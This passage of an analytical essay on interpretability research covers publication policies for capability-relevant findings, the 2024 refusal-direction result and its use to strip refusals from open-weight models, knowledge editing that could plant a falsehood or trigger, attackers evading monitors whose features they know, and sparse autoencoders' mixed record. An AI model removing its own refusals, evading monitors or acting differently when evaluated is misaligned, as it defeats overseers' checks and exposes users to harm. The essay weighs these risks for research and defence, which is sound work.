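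A commenter on Soares's essay made what I would call the best case for openness if it were not limited to tools.

On this argument, interpretability includes software as well as theory, and software improves because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix small faults. The commenter would rather have capabilities arrive six months earlier, with everyone able to look inside their models easily, than have them arrive later with nobody able to do so.

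The argument is convincing for software libraries but much less so for insights, which don't need thousands of users. The induction head papers, for example, gave H3's designers an idea about which abilities to test. Open publication also hasn't guaranteed wide use. In January 2025, after years in which much of the field had published freely, Sharkey and colleagues still found few interpretability tools in practical use for safety.

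The main argument that safety and capabilities are hard to separate is that both rest on the same knowledge. One researcher whom Hobbhahn and Chan consulted thought that proper alignment might require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that performs about as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Anyone with that knowledge could probably also build much better models. On this view, current interpretability work provides too little understanding to be dangerous or to help much with alignment.

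Induction heads provided a useful test for designers before they led to a practical safety tool, so a modest finding can help capabilities first. Steering vectors, on the other hand, let researchers change a model's behaviour without understanding most of its computation. Some critics therefore wanted the field to focus on questions close to safety, such as how models represent values, and to avoid general studies of how transformers work. Defenders of the general studies answered that narrow projects solve only problems that someone has already noticed.

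Basic research on training or architecture carries the same risk, usually with less benefit for safety, so it is also fair to ask why interpretability should face this scrutiny. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues treat the problem as one for AI research in general and recommend that AI laboratories adopt publication policies. Another researcher consulted in 2023 thought the choice of project mattered more than the decision to publish, since work that would do harm once published is probably not the best work to start.

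### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a team can either publish a finding or share it only with people it trusts. Publication would speed up safety research by S months and capabilities by C months, and the probability that someone else will soon publish the same finding is p. The numbers below are invented.

Assume that every month by which capabilities arrive sooner cancels one month of safety work. Assume also that the trusted circle gets half the safety benefit without leaking anything, and that secrecy costs a quarter of a month in extra effort. If someone else publishes soon, the team has paid that cost for nothing. Otherwise, it avoids the loss of C months and gives up half of S:

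benefit of withholding = (1 − p) × (C − S/2) − 0.25

| Case | S (months) | C (months) | p | Benefit of withholding (months) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small capability gain | 2 | 0.5 | 50% | −0.50 | Publish |
| Large capability gain | 2 | 3 | 50% | +0.75 | Withhold |
| Large gains for both | 8 | 3 | 50% | −0.75 | Publish |
| Large capability gain, others close behind | 2 | 3 | 90% | −0.05 | Publish |

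Withholding can only be right here if C is larger than half of S. The chance of rediscovery can make secrecy pointless, as in the last row, but it can never justify withholding a finding that the team should otherwise publish. For induction heads, p was probably high because researchers had already worked with recall tasks for a long time.

The result also depends on the assumption about the trusted circle. If tools need wide use to become good, the circle might get only a tenth of the safety benefit, and withholding would be better only if C exceeded nine tenths of S. If understanding and capability always grow together, C is a fixed fraction of S. The choice then matters more for more powerful findings, but the better option stays the same, except that small findings are never worth the effort of hiding. Soares's position requires the fraction to be high for the findings that matter most.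 His critics think it is low, and nobody has measured it.

### What organisations did

The idea of withholding AI research is older than this debate. In Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, said that selective openness would definitely set research back but was worth it. Several experts suggested borrowing a practice from computer security, where researchers report a flaw privately and publish once engineers have had time to fix it. This works for flaws because a fix makes publication safer, but it transfers poorly to insights that make models more capable, since there is nothing to fix and waiting only delays the effect.

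Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, went further than most and published its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in July 2022, before H3 appeared. The company used "infohazard" to mean information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence. The policy let only named individuals know about secret projects, selected groups know about private ones, and anyone know about public ones. Any new project that could conceivably lead to capabilities progress was to start as secret.

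Conjecture justified the short lists of names with a probability calculation. If each person has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that 30 people all do so is 0.95^30, or about 21%. It is 74% if each person's chance is 99%, and only 4% if it is 90%. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that people leak independently of each other, but it shows why a large trusted network is harder to run than a small one.

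Before a secret project could become private, all its members and Conjecture's infohazard coordinator had to agree. Before a private project could become public, all its members had to agree again and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to approve, though Conjecture had not yet decided who these outsiders would be. Groups at other organisations could learn about private projects, so the policy allowed the kind of sharing that Soares later recommended. Staff who deliberately leaked a secret would lose their jobs.

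Conjecture was less clear about what counted as dangerous. Its examples were code, techniques and theories that make networks train faster, along with the news that the company was using or interested in such a technique. A reader complained that Conjecture had described a procedure but left the judgement to project leaders and the coordinator. The induction head papers offered no faster way to train a network, so they don't match the examples, but they could easily have fallen under the broad rule about conceivable progress.

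Some of Conjecture's people had come from EleutherAI, an open-source research group, where they had found such information hard to handle in public. EleutherAI kept working in the open and said it had always weighed the benefits and drawbacks of each release.

Apollo Research (2023) adopted a similar policy in July 2023, with the same three levels. Hobbhahn, its director, drafted the policy with one other person, and it put much of his April proposal into practice. New projects started as secret, and anyone who wanted to share one more widely had to justify doing so. The policy explicitly covered fundamental insights into how AI works that could speed up progress without a matching gain in safety. The director normally set the level after consulting whoever had proposed the project, although Apollo said it might later give trusted outsiders a say.

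Anthropic's papers had inspired H3 and Hyena. When asked about Hyena in 2023, the company said that it considered no research area automatically safe to publish. It said it weighed the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and sent difficult cases to a formal review. It would not say what it regarded as safe, because it thought a detailed discussion would itself be irresponsible. Anthropic has continued to publish a great deal of interpretability research.

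None of these three organisations named an interpretability result that it had held back, and no confirmed case seems to be public. This is weak evidence about how often results are withheld, because outsiders wouldn't see a result that was successfully kept secret. Conjecture even wanted to hide the number of secret projects from staff who did not need to know it. An organisation could publish a yearly count of withheld projects without describing them, but none of the three committed to doing so in its policy. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a policy prevents harm, protects a commercial lead, or goes unused.

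In late 2025, Apollo Research still started new projects at the highest privacy level and removed sensitive information from its publications, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The statement describes the danger in general terms, as research reaching the wrong parties, and no longer mentions insights that speed up AI progress.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure to make partial secrecy easier to check. The levels are meant to let researchers share the evidence for a claim without sharing everything that could make a model more capable. Only claims that will inform deployment or governance decisions must meet the full requirements, while exploratory work faces lighter ones. The same levels apply to dangerous information and trade secrets, which is practical for companies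 but could make it harder to tell which of the two a company is protecting.

The original worry, that publishing findings would speed up AI progress, has lost some of its prominence. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues sort the risks of interpretability into false confidence, failure in deployment, malicious use and neglect of other safety work, with no category for faster AI progress. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, goes further and calls for methods with a clear path from analysis to better models, citing attention sinks as a success. Researchers who take this view see capability gains as a purpose of the work rather than an externality.

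Some papers now address the matter in a paragraph. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), which presents a method for tracing the circuit a model uses on a single prompt, includes a statement on its broader impacts. According to the statement, the method does not improve a model's ability to generate text, and it enables no new attacks on closed models because it needs access to weights and activations. Neither point addresses the route from induction heads to H3. The statement acknowledges another indirect risk, that someone could use such findings to locate and alter the circuits that keep an open-weight model safe.

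## The refusal direction: a finding that serves defenders and attackers

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as for help making a bomb. In 2024, researchers found that refusal depended largely on one direction in the activations of the chat models they studied. The finding showed how shallow safety training can be, and it gave people a cheaper way to undo that training. The possible misuse was obvious in advance, unlike the influence of induction heads on H3, and the researchers explained why they published anyway.

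### What the researchers found

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They first looked for a refusal circuit, but standard methods gave only a rough outline and little insight, so they looked for a feature instead. Removing a single direction from a model's activations made it comply with many harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, and barely changed its other abilities. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list five books about machine learning, saying it would be unethical and possibly harmful.

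Removing and adding the direction had opposite effects, which is much better evidence than a probe alone could have given. The group did not claim to know what the direction stands for, and did not know how a model computes it from the words of a request. "Refusal direction" is a convenient name, and the direction might represent harm, danger or something no person could name.

The result suggests that safety training leaves a model's harmful knowledge largely in place and mainly affects whether the model uses it. The group pointed to other research in which fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, seemed to adjust existing circuits more than it built new ones. They also found the direction in base models, which have not had chat or safety training.

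*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) traced refusal through the published training stages of OLMo, an open-weight model. The base model hardly refused anything, and removing the direction measured in it made almost no difference. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the harmful prompts in the test and had a direction that controlled refusal. The later stages mostly preserved this direction. A base model may already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and fine-tuning may connect this distinction to refusing, which would fit both studies.

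### How later work revised the finding

Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions, in every model it tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including those on safety grounds and those where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague, and found that each had its own direction. But steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, which helps explain why a single direction had seemed sufficient. Removing directions, by contrast, left other components of refusal in place.

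Another revision matters more for defence. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. A jailbreak (a way to make a model ignore its safety training) can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A monitor could therefore look for that representation even when the model complies. This helps a company that runs the model on its own computers, but someone with a private copy of an open-weight model has no reason to run the monitor.

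*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) adds that steering directions can seem to control behaviour more completely than they do, because suppressing an answer is only part of producing a full refusal. So the 2024 paper overstated how simple refusal is, but its practical warning still holds, because the intervention worked on the models it tested.

### The decision to publish

The group first described the finding in April 2024 in a post on an AI safety forum, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, where they asked whether publishing a new jailbreak did more good than harm. They argued that publishing it introduced no new risk. Other teams had already shown that anyone could cheaply undo safety training by fine-tuning a model on harmful examples. The base versions of all the models in the study, which had never had safety training, were also public. The benefits the researchers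 named were better-informed decisions about whether to release the weights of more powerful models and an incentive to develop sturdier safety training.

The paper that followed in June was a little more cautious. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards, but did not think it substantially changed the risk from open-weight models. They put the computing cost of using the method on a model with 70 billion parameters at under $5.

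The comparison with fine-tuning is mostly convincing when applied to skilled attackers, who already had a working method, but less so for everyone else, because an attack that is "already possible" might take an engineer a weekend or a beginner a few minutes. The conference version's abstract presents the technique as simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning, which fits the June wording better than the April claim of no new risk.

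The argument from base models seems weaker. A base model doesn't refuse, but it needs further training to follow instructions reliably and be a useful assistant. Someone who removes the refusals from a finished chat model keeps all the helpfulness that the developer paid to train into it.

The same earlier work also reduces the benefit of publishing. If it had already shown that fine-tuning could easily undo safety training, people deciding whether to release a model's weights had already been warned. The new paper added an explanation and a reason to think that the weakness came from how safety training works and was not peculiar to a few models. That was probably worth publishing, but the paper could have included fewer practical details. The group released a working demonstration with the April post, and the stated reasons support disclosure in general more than they support releasing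 the demonstration.

### What attackers and defenders gained

Others soon used the finding to remove refusals from open-weight models, which no longer requires machine learning expertise or expensive hardware. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), which proposes a defence, cites an audit that found more than 8,600 open-weight models with modified safety behaviour in public repositories, where they had been downloaded tens of millions of times. These figures suggest considerable demand, but downloads are not evidence of harm. It is also unclear how much publishing the finding contributed, because people would have made some of these models by fine-tuning anyway.

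The same paper cites an experiment in which novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate on dual-use biology tasks as novices who had only the internet. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting the information despite the safeguards. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models can help with such tasks than that refusals had been stopping people from getting that help.

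Later papers could count the 2024 method among the existing risks. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* argues that its own technique adds little risk because simpler attacks, fine-tuning and direct changes to a model's weights, already dominate. In 2024, the same argument rested on fine-tuning alone. Each judgement may be right on its own, but if every paper compares its risk with everything already published, many small increases in risk can add up to a large one that no paper has to justify.

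*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) is more specific about who gains. It extends the finding to state space models and hybrids, the kinds of architecture that H3 helped to develop. Its ethics statement says that attackers gain little on ordinary transformers, where effective methods already exist, but gain something on architectures for which nobody had established a method. It describes the added risk as "real but narrower than it first appears" and outweighed by the defensive value. This is a better argument than a general appeal to earlier work, because it identifies the models for which publication can't be justified by saying that methods already exist.

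Defenders gained a measurement they could use during training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) applies it to preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two answers. If the rejected answer expresses the refusal direction much more strongly than the chosen one, the pair may teach the model to refuse less. The researchers ranked the pairs by this gap and dropped those with the largest gaps. They tried this and two related methods on models with up to 70 billion parameters, and separately checked whether the models still complied with safe requests, because a model that refuses everything would also appear safe.

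Other researchers try to make refusals harder to remove. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* reports that training on refusals with more varied openings can spread refusal over more directions and weaken the attack. *Decoy Direction Optimization* alters a finished model so that the direction an attacker finds is less useful. *INSEP* (2026) aims to make the refusal direction impossible to isolate. It compares itself with several earlier defences and notes how the researchers behind each one evaluated it. The 2024 paper has led at least to many attempts at the sturdier methods its researchers hoped for.

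Attackers benefit sooner than defenders, though. An attack based on a published method works immediately on models that people have already downloaded. A defence protects only the models whose developers adopt it before release, and nobody can recall the older copies. As open-weight models improve, the older ones matter less, so defenders gain more in the long run if developers apply the research.

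### Editing what a model believes

Knowledge editing changes a fact in a model without retraining the whole model. Researchers locate the part of the network that supplies the fact, then alter some of its parameters. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a web service whose language model reveals an administrator's password whenever a user includes a secret trigger word. Editing the responsible layer could break the link between the trigger and the password while leaving most other behaviour unchanged.

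The same operation could plant a falsehood in a model. Users will notice that a model's refusals have been removed, and usually want this, but a planted falsehood can harm a user who doesn't know the model was changed. Someone might publish a model that answers thousands of ordinary questions correctly but gives false advice about one medicine. General ability tests would be unlikely to include a question about that medicine.

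Early editing methods often damaged a model's other abilities, and Barez and colleagues report in their survey that newer ones have largely reduced these side effects. This is a clear improvement for someone correcting an error, but the side effects might also have alerted a victim to a harmful edit, so Barez and colleagues expect more precise methods to make such edits harder to detect. They recommend controlling who can change a deployed model and keeping the model open to audits. A company can do both for a model on its own servers. With an open-weight model, a user can compare a copy's parameters with the original, but many legitimate changes also alter them, and a difference alone doesn't show how the model's answers have changed.

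Researchers had noticed this double use before the refusal paper appeared. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review from April 2024, the same month as the forum post, observed that precise editing could remove private data or dangerous knowledge from a model, but could also be used for censorship. The edit may be the same in both cases, and people disagree only about which knowledge a model should lose.

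### What researchers should disclose

Barez and colleagues class malicious exploitation of interpretability as a current risk and failures of deployed interpretability tools as a near-term one. They describe attackers who edit or steer models, and attackers who read a published analysis of a refusal circuit and write requests that do not activate it. Attackers who knew which features a monitor uses could evade it in a similar way, which is a concern for any company that sells such monitors.

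They advise developers to combine several unrelated safeguards and to test them against an adversary who knows exactly how they work, since secrets leak. This also makes openness less risky, because a safeguard that survives such a test loses little when someone publishes its design. The survey compares interpretability with red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its faults, and argues that better understanding of complex systems has often helped both attackers and defenders.

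The survey's advice that researchers withhold the most dangerous details is harder to apply because it sets no threshold for what is too dangerous to publish. Researchers must make much the same judgement as those who worry about speeding up capabilities. The survey also recommends that researchers work with developers to fix a deployed model's failures before publishing.

*BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a tool for checking how firmly models refuse dangerous biology requests, is more concrete about when to contact a developer. It recommends doing so before publishing a newly found internal mechanism that could disable refusals. The paper published its own findings openly because anyone could observe the behaviour they described through ordinary testing. Early warning works best for a closed model, because the developer can change every running copy. If the model is open-weight, the developer can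 use the warning to improve the next release but cannot repair the copies people already have.

A team can also publish a finding but hold back the files that make misuse easiest. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) presents a way to strengthen selected refusals by editing a small part of a model, and acknowledges that someone could invert the edit to suppress them. The public release contains what others need to reproduce the strengthening, but researchers must request the more sensitive components and pass a vetting process. A capable attacker might still rebuild these components from the paper, so the restriction protects mainly against people who would use a finished tool but could not make one. It still seems worthwhile, given what happened with the refusal direction.

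### The safeguards question

NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the refusal paper, asks researchers to complete a checklist. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for responsibly releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Under the guidelines, answering "not applicable" means the paper poses no such risks.

Several interpretability papers from 2026 give that answer. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) says its topic "seems unrelated to this". *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) says it releases steering code but no new models or data. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), another steering paper, gives a similar reason and adds that it shows harmful examples only under a content warning. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) releases networks trained to break activations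 into features and describes them as having "no demonstrated dual-use risk".

These examples do not show how common the answer is, and in most of them it seems correct for the question as written. Steering code is neither a dataset nor a model, and researchers can discuss the misuse of a method under the checklist's separate question on broader impacts. But the question covers only the data or models a team releases, while the guidelines treat "not applicable" as a statement about the paper's risks. Read literally, the question would not cover the refusal direction, which spread as a method.

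*ThinkSafe* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, answers "yes" and says it releases refusals and harmless reasoning examples that have passed a safety filter, but no harmful prompts and no models more harmful than the ones it started from. Computational linguistics conferences use a different checklist, and they now publish the completed form with each accepted paper, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Readers can compare what researchers said about the risks with what the method does.

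## Sparse autoencoders: how a field concentrated on one method

The researchers who found the refusal direction knew what they were looking for and could collect examples of it. Probes and steering vectors usually need such examples, so they are poor at finding features that nobody has thought of. Sparse autoencoders seemed to avoid this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent a model's activations using a few features from a large dictionary. It would list the model's features first, and researchers would then work out what each one meant.

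Between 2023 and early 2025, much of the field focused on sparse autoencoders. Then several groups compared them with simpler methods on practical tasks and found that the autoencoders rarely did better.

### Why features overlap

The case for sparse autoencoders starts from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has activations by overlapping them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in small networks trained to compress five invented features into two activations and then recover all five. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% absence, it kept all five,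 spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

This arrangement causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature seems slightly active whenever its neighbour is. The network can filter this out by subtracting a small amount, here 0.31, from every reading and setting negative results to zero.

| Reading for feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
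| Only feature 1 is active | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| The same, filtered | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 3 are active | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| The same, filtered | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the filter works, though it weakens the true value. When features 1 and 3 are both active, the filtered readings show feature 2, which is absent, and miss features 1 and 3. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are rare. If each of the five features is absent 90% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about 8% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is absent half the time.

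A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions nearly at right angles can grow exponentially with n, so larger networks have room for many more features. Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks might be noisy imitations of much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron, but warned that it was very unclear which of their results would carry over from toy models. They also had trouble defining "feature". They settled on a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular.

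Theorists have since worked out some of the limits. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), for a single linear step to read back every combination of active features, a layer's width must grow nearly with the square of the number of active features. For some families of tasks, computing the features takes more width than storing the results. These results don't establish that a language model has one definite list of features, which many people hoped sparse autoencoders would find.

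### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns a list of n activations, x, into a much longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero. The decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from f. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write the two steps as:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec. Each entry of f is called a latent and has its own direction, stored as a column of W_dec. Lieberum and colleagues avoid calling latents "features" because a learned direction may not match any concept the language model uses. The function σ sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which training also adjusts.

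The loss, which training tries to make small, has a reconstruction term and a sparsity term:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of nonzero latents)

The first term is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations. The second adds λ for every active latent. Earlier versions penalised the sum of the latents' values, or kept only a fixed number of the largest ones.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the dictionary has three latents: dogs along (1, 0), numbers along (0, 1), and legal language along (0.6, 0.8). At one word, the activations are x = (3, 4.2). If the encoder uses the same three directions and no offsets, the latents start at 3, 4.2 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.2 = 5.16. A threshold of 4.5 leaves only legal language. The decoder then outputs 5.16 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (3.10, 4.13), which is close to x. With other thresholds, the autoencoder could have rebuilt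 x exactly from dogs and numbers.

| Active latents | Squared error | Loss if λ = 0.1 | Loss if λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal language (5.16) | 0.0144 | 0.1144 | 0.0244 |
| Dogs (3) and numbers (4.2) | 0 | 0.2000 | 0.0200 |
| None | 26.64 | 26.64 | 26.64 |

With λ at 0.1, describing the word as legal language gives the lower loss, and with λ at 0.01, describing it as dogs and numbers does. We can't tell from the activations alone which description is right, because the word might come from a contract or from a sentence about how many dogs someone owns. A real autoencoder must use one set of weights and thresholds for billions of words, which rules out many bad descriptions, but the researcher's choice of λ still affects which features appear.

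Training doesn't name the latents, so a researcher reads the passages on which a latent is most active and guesses what they have in common. Because there can be millions of latents, researchers usually have a language model write these explanations. To score an explanation, they give it to a model along with new passages, ask the model to predict how active the latent will be on each, and compare the predictions with the real values.

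### The rise of the method

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) applied sparse autoencoders to a deliberately simple model. *The Story So Far*, a popular account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a feature for God in a model with 512 neurons. In 2024 companies moved to models in public use. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference work that mixes published figures with its own estimates, lists 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and 16 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.

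In May 2024 Anthropic also let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which the company had amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. The demo was easy to understand and fun to try, and it showed that the feature influenced what the model wrote. It did not test whether this kind of steering required a sparse autoencoder, since researchers could already make steering vectors from a few contrasting examples.

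The belief behind this work was reasonable. If neurons were hard to read because of superposition, and an autoencoder could undo it, researchers would be able to translate any activation into concepts, which would make almost every other problem in interpretability easier. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. Anthropic and OpenAI were working on the method too, which made it a highly respectable subject for newcomers.

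Sparse autoencoders also gave researchers something to improve. A paper could report progress if its new design rebuilt activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. But in 2024 Lieberum and colleagues called the technique immature and noted that nobody agreed on a reliable measure of an autoencoder's quality.

Most published evidence was favourable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) mention work that used the method to remove bias from classifiers and to find unwanted features in a model of human preferences. They note that such papers each studied one example in detail and varied in how carefully they compared sparse autoencoders with other methods. They also found surprisingly few published negative results. Failed projects may have gone unreported, or few people may have compared sparse autoencoders with other methods.

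### Free tools and the choice of what to study

Anyone with a modest computer can train a probe, but training a full set of sparse autoencoders takes far more computing resources. Training each autoencoder means running a language model over billions of tokens and either storing the activations or recomputing them. For Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model with nine billion parameters, storing activations from eight billion tokens takes about 100 tebibytes for one location in one layer. Some of the most ambitious earlier work also used closed models, so outsiders couldn't build on it.

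Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders, for free in the summer of 2024. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total, though Lieberum and colleagues say many probably overlap. The team used more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* advertised a demonstration on the website Neuronpedia that let people explore the latents without writing code.

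No outside group was likely to repeat this for another model, so the release largely determined what was cheap to study.

| Gemma 2 model | Layers with autoencoders | Largest dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, base | All 26 | About 1 million latents, at three layers |
| 9B, base | All 42 | About 1 million latents, at three layers |
| 27B, base | 3 of 46 | About 131,000 latents |
| 9B, chat | 3 of 42 | About 131,000 latents |

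A student could trace a concept through every layer of the two smaller base models, but doing the same on the largest model or a chat model required training new autoencoders first. Yet many safety questions concern chat models, because those models refuse requests, flatter users and are targeted by jailbreaks.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) filled much of this gap. It covers every layer of all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in base and chat versions. The company stored about 110 petabytes of data to make it and believes it is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. In its announcement, the company says the first Gemma Scope enabled research on hallucination, secrets stored in a model, and training safer models. One later study, *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), builds on the new tools and therefore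 examines fine-tuning in Gemma 3.

No one seems to have published a count of how many papers used Gemma Scope, or of how many would have studied something else without it, so the size of its effect is unknown. It probably drew research toward sparse autoencoders and the Gemma models, because free autoencoders made both much easier to study, while researchers who preferred another approach to finding unknown features got no such help. Google DeepMind said it wanted to let outsiders attempt more ambitious work, and it probably succeeded. The tools also made it easier to test whether the method worked, and Google DeepMind's own researchers used them for one of the tests that most weakened confidence in it.

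### Tests against simpler methods

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the team that had built Gemma Scope, published a comparison of sparse autoencoders and ordinary linear probes for detecting whether a user's prompt had a harmful purpose. They expected the autoencoders to do better on unfamiliar prompts. Their reasoning was that a probe that uses all the activations can pick up accidental patterns in its training data, whereas one that uses a few meaningful latents should have to rely on the concept itself.

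The researchers took harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, for instance by asking how many words an alarming text contained. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 1,014 similar ones. They also tested on 3,850 examples from different datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

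They scored each probe by the chance that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data, 1.0 on the similar prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single latent from the original Gemma Scope could not fit the training data. A probe combining about 20 latents could, and it worked well on similar prompts, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to do better.

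The chat autoencoders in the first Gemma Scope were trained on ordinary text formatted as chat, without the model's own replies, which might have put them at a disadvantage. Smith and colleagues therefore trained them further on real chat data, but this closed only about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations. On similar prompts it did almost as well as a probe on the original activations, but on unfamiliar prompts it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the improved autoencoders. The reconstructions had evidently lost some information about harmful intent.

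The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated the two datasets responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and similar giveaways before running the comparison, which improved the linear probe, so the result somewhat understates what autoencoders contributed.

The result also comes from a single task, and the researchers were unsure why the latents failed. The model may not represent "harmful intent" as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do poorly. Or the concepts may be there and the autoencoder may have learned them badly. Either way, the latents were less useful than a direction found by another method that needed far less computation, minutes at most.

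In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues tested many more datasets, under conditions chosen to suit sparse autoencoders, such as scarce or mislabelled training examples. The autoencoders beat simple methods on some datasets, but not consistently. Combinations of methods that included autoencoders did not consistently outperform combinations without them. Simple methods could also find the kind of dataset flaws that autoencoders had seemed especially good at finding.

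*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in which an encouraging result disappeared once the researchers had worked hard on the alternative. They had wanted the autoencoders to perform better. An earlier post of theirs was more positive than the final paper, so anyone who stopped at the first comparison would have published the opposite impression. Two of the five researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had also worked on Gemma Scope and on the test of harmful intent, so this was not a fully independent check on Google DeepMind. But they had little reason to make the method look bad after putting so much work into it.

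Smith and colleagues cite other groups that found poor results when they used autoencoders to make models forget information, steer models, or detect deception. They considered no single failure decisive. The shortage of successes worried them more, because they expected a major advance to be easier to demonstrate.

Researchers also began to doubt the usual measures of progress. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic scores for explanations did not distinguish trained networks from random ones. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to latents that are active more often, because a simple average can also mislead. If most latents each detect one pair of adjacent words, they are trivial to explain, and the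 average is high even if the few latents that matter are incomprehensible.

Barez and colleagues list further faults in their 2026 survey. Some latents never activate, others duplicate each other, and autoencoders that start from different random numbers can learn different features. The last fault is probably the most damaging to the original hope, because if a model had one true list of features and the method found it, the starting numbers should hardly matter.

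Smith and colleagues concluded that the field had probably over-invested in sparse autoencoders, and they made basic research on them a lower priority. They still expected the method to help when researchers don't know what they are looking for.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change. The team had given up complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal and would instead work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI safe. The team said that much of this work would no longer count as mechanistic interpretability, and that it didn't mind.

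One reason was disappointment with existing methods. Autoencoders still failed to account for part of a model's activations, and larger ones kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed. When researchers disable one component of a model, others partly take over its job, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Modern systems also reason at length and use tools over many steps, which most of these methods handle poorly. The other, more hopeful reason was that by 2025 models showed behaviour such as evaluation awareness on their own, so researchers could study problems that had previously been theoretical.

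The team now measures its progress with proxy tasks, which researchers can attempt on today's models and score objectively. Success at a proxy task should be evidence of progress toward a larger goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress evaluation awareness in a current model. Reconstructing activations more accurately does not qualify, because nobody knows how much accuracy is enough or what it would allow them to do. The team thinks that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it learned little about whether autoencoders worked, and that it would have found out sooner by using proxy tasks.

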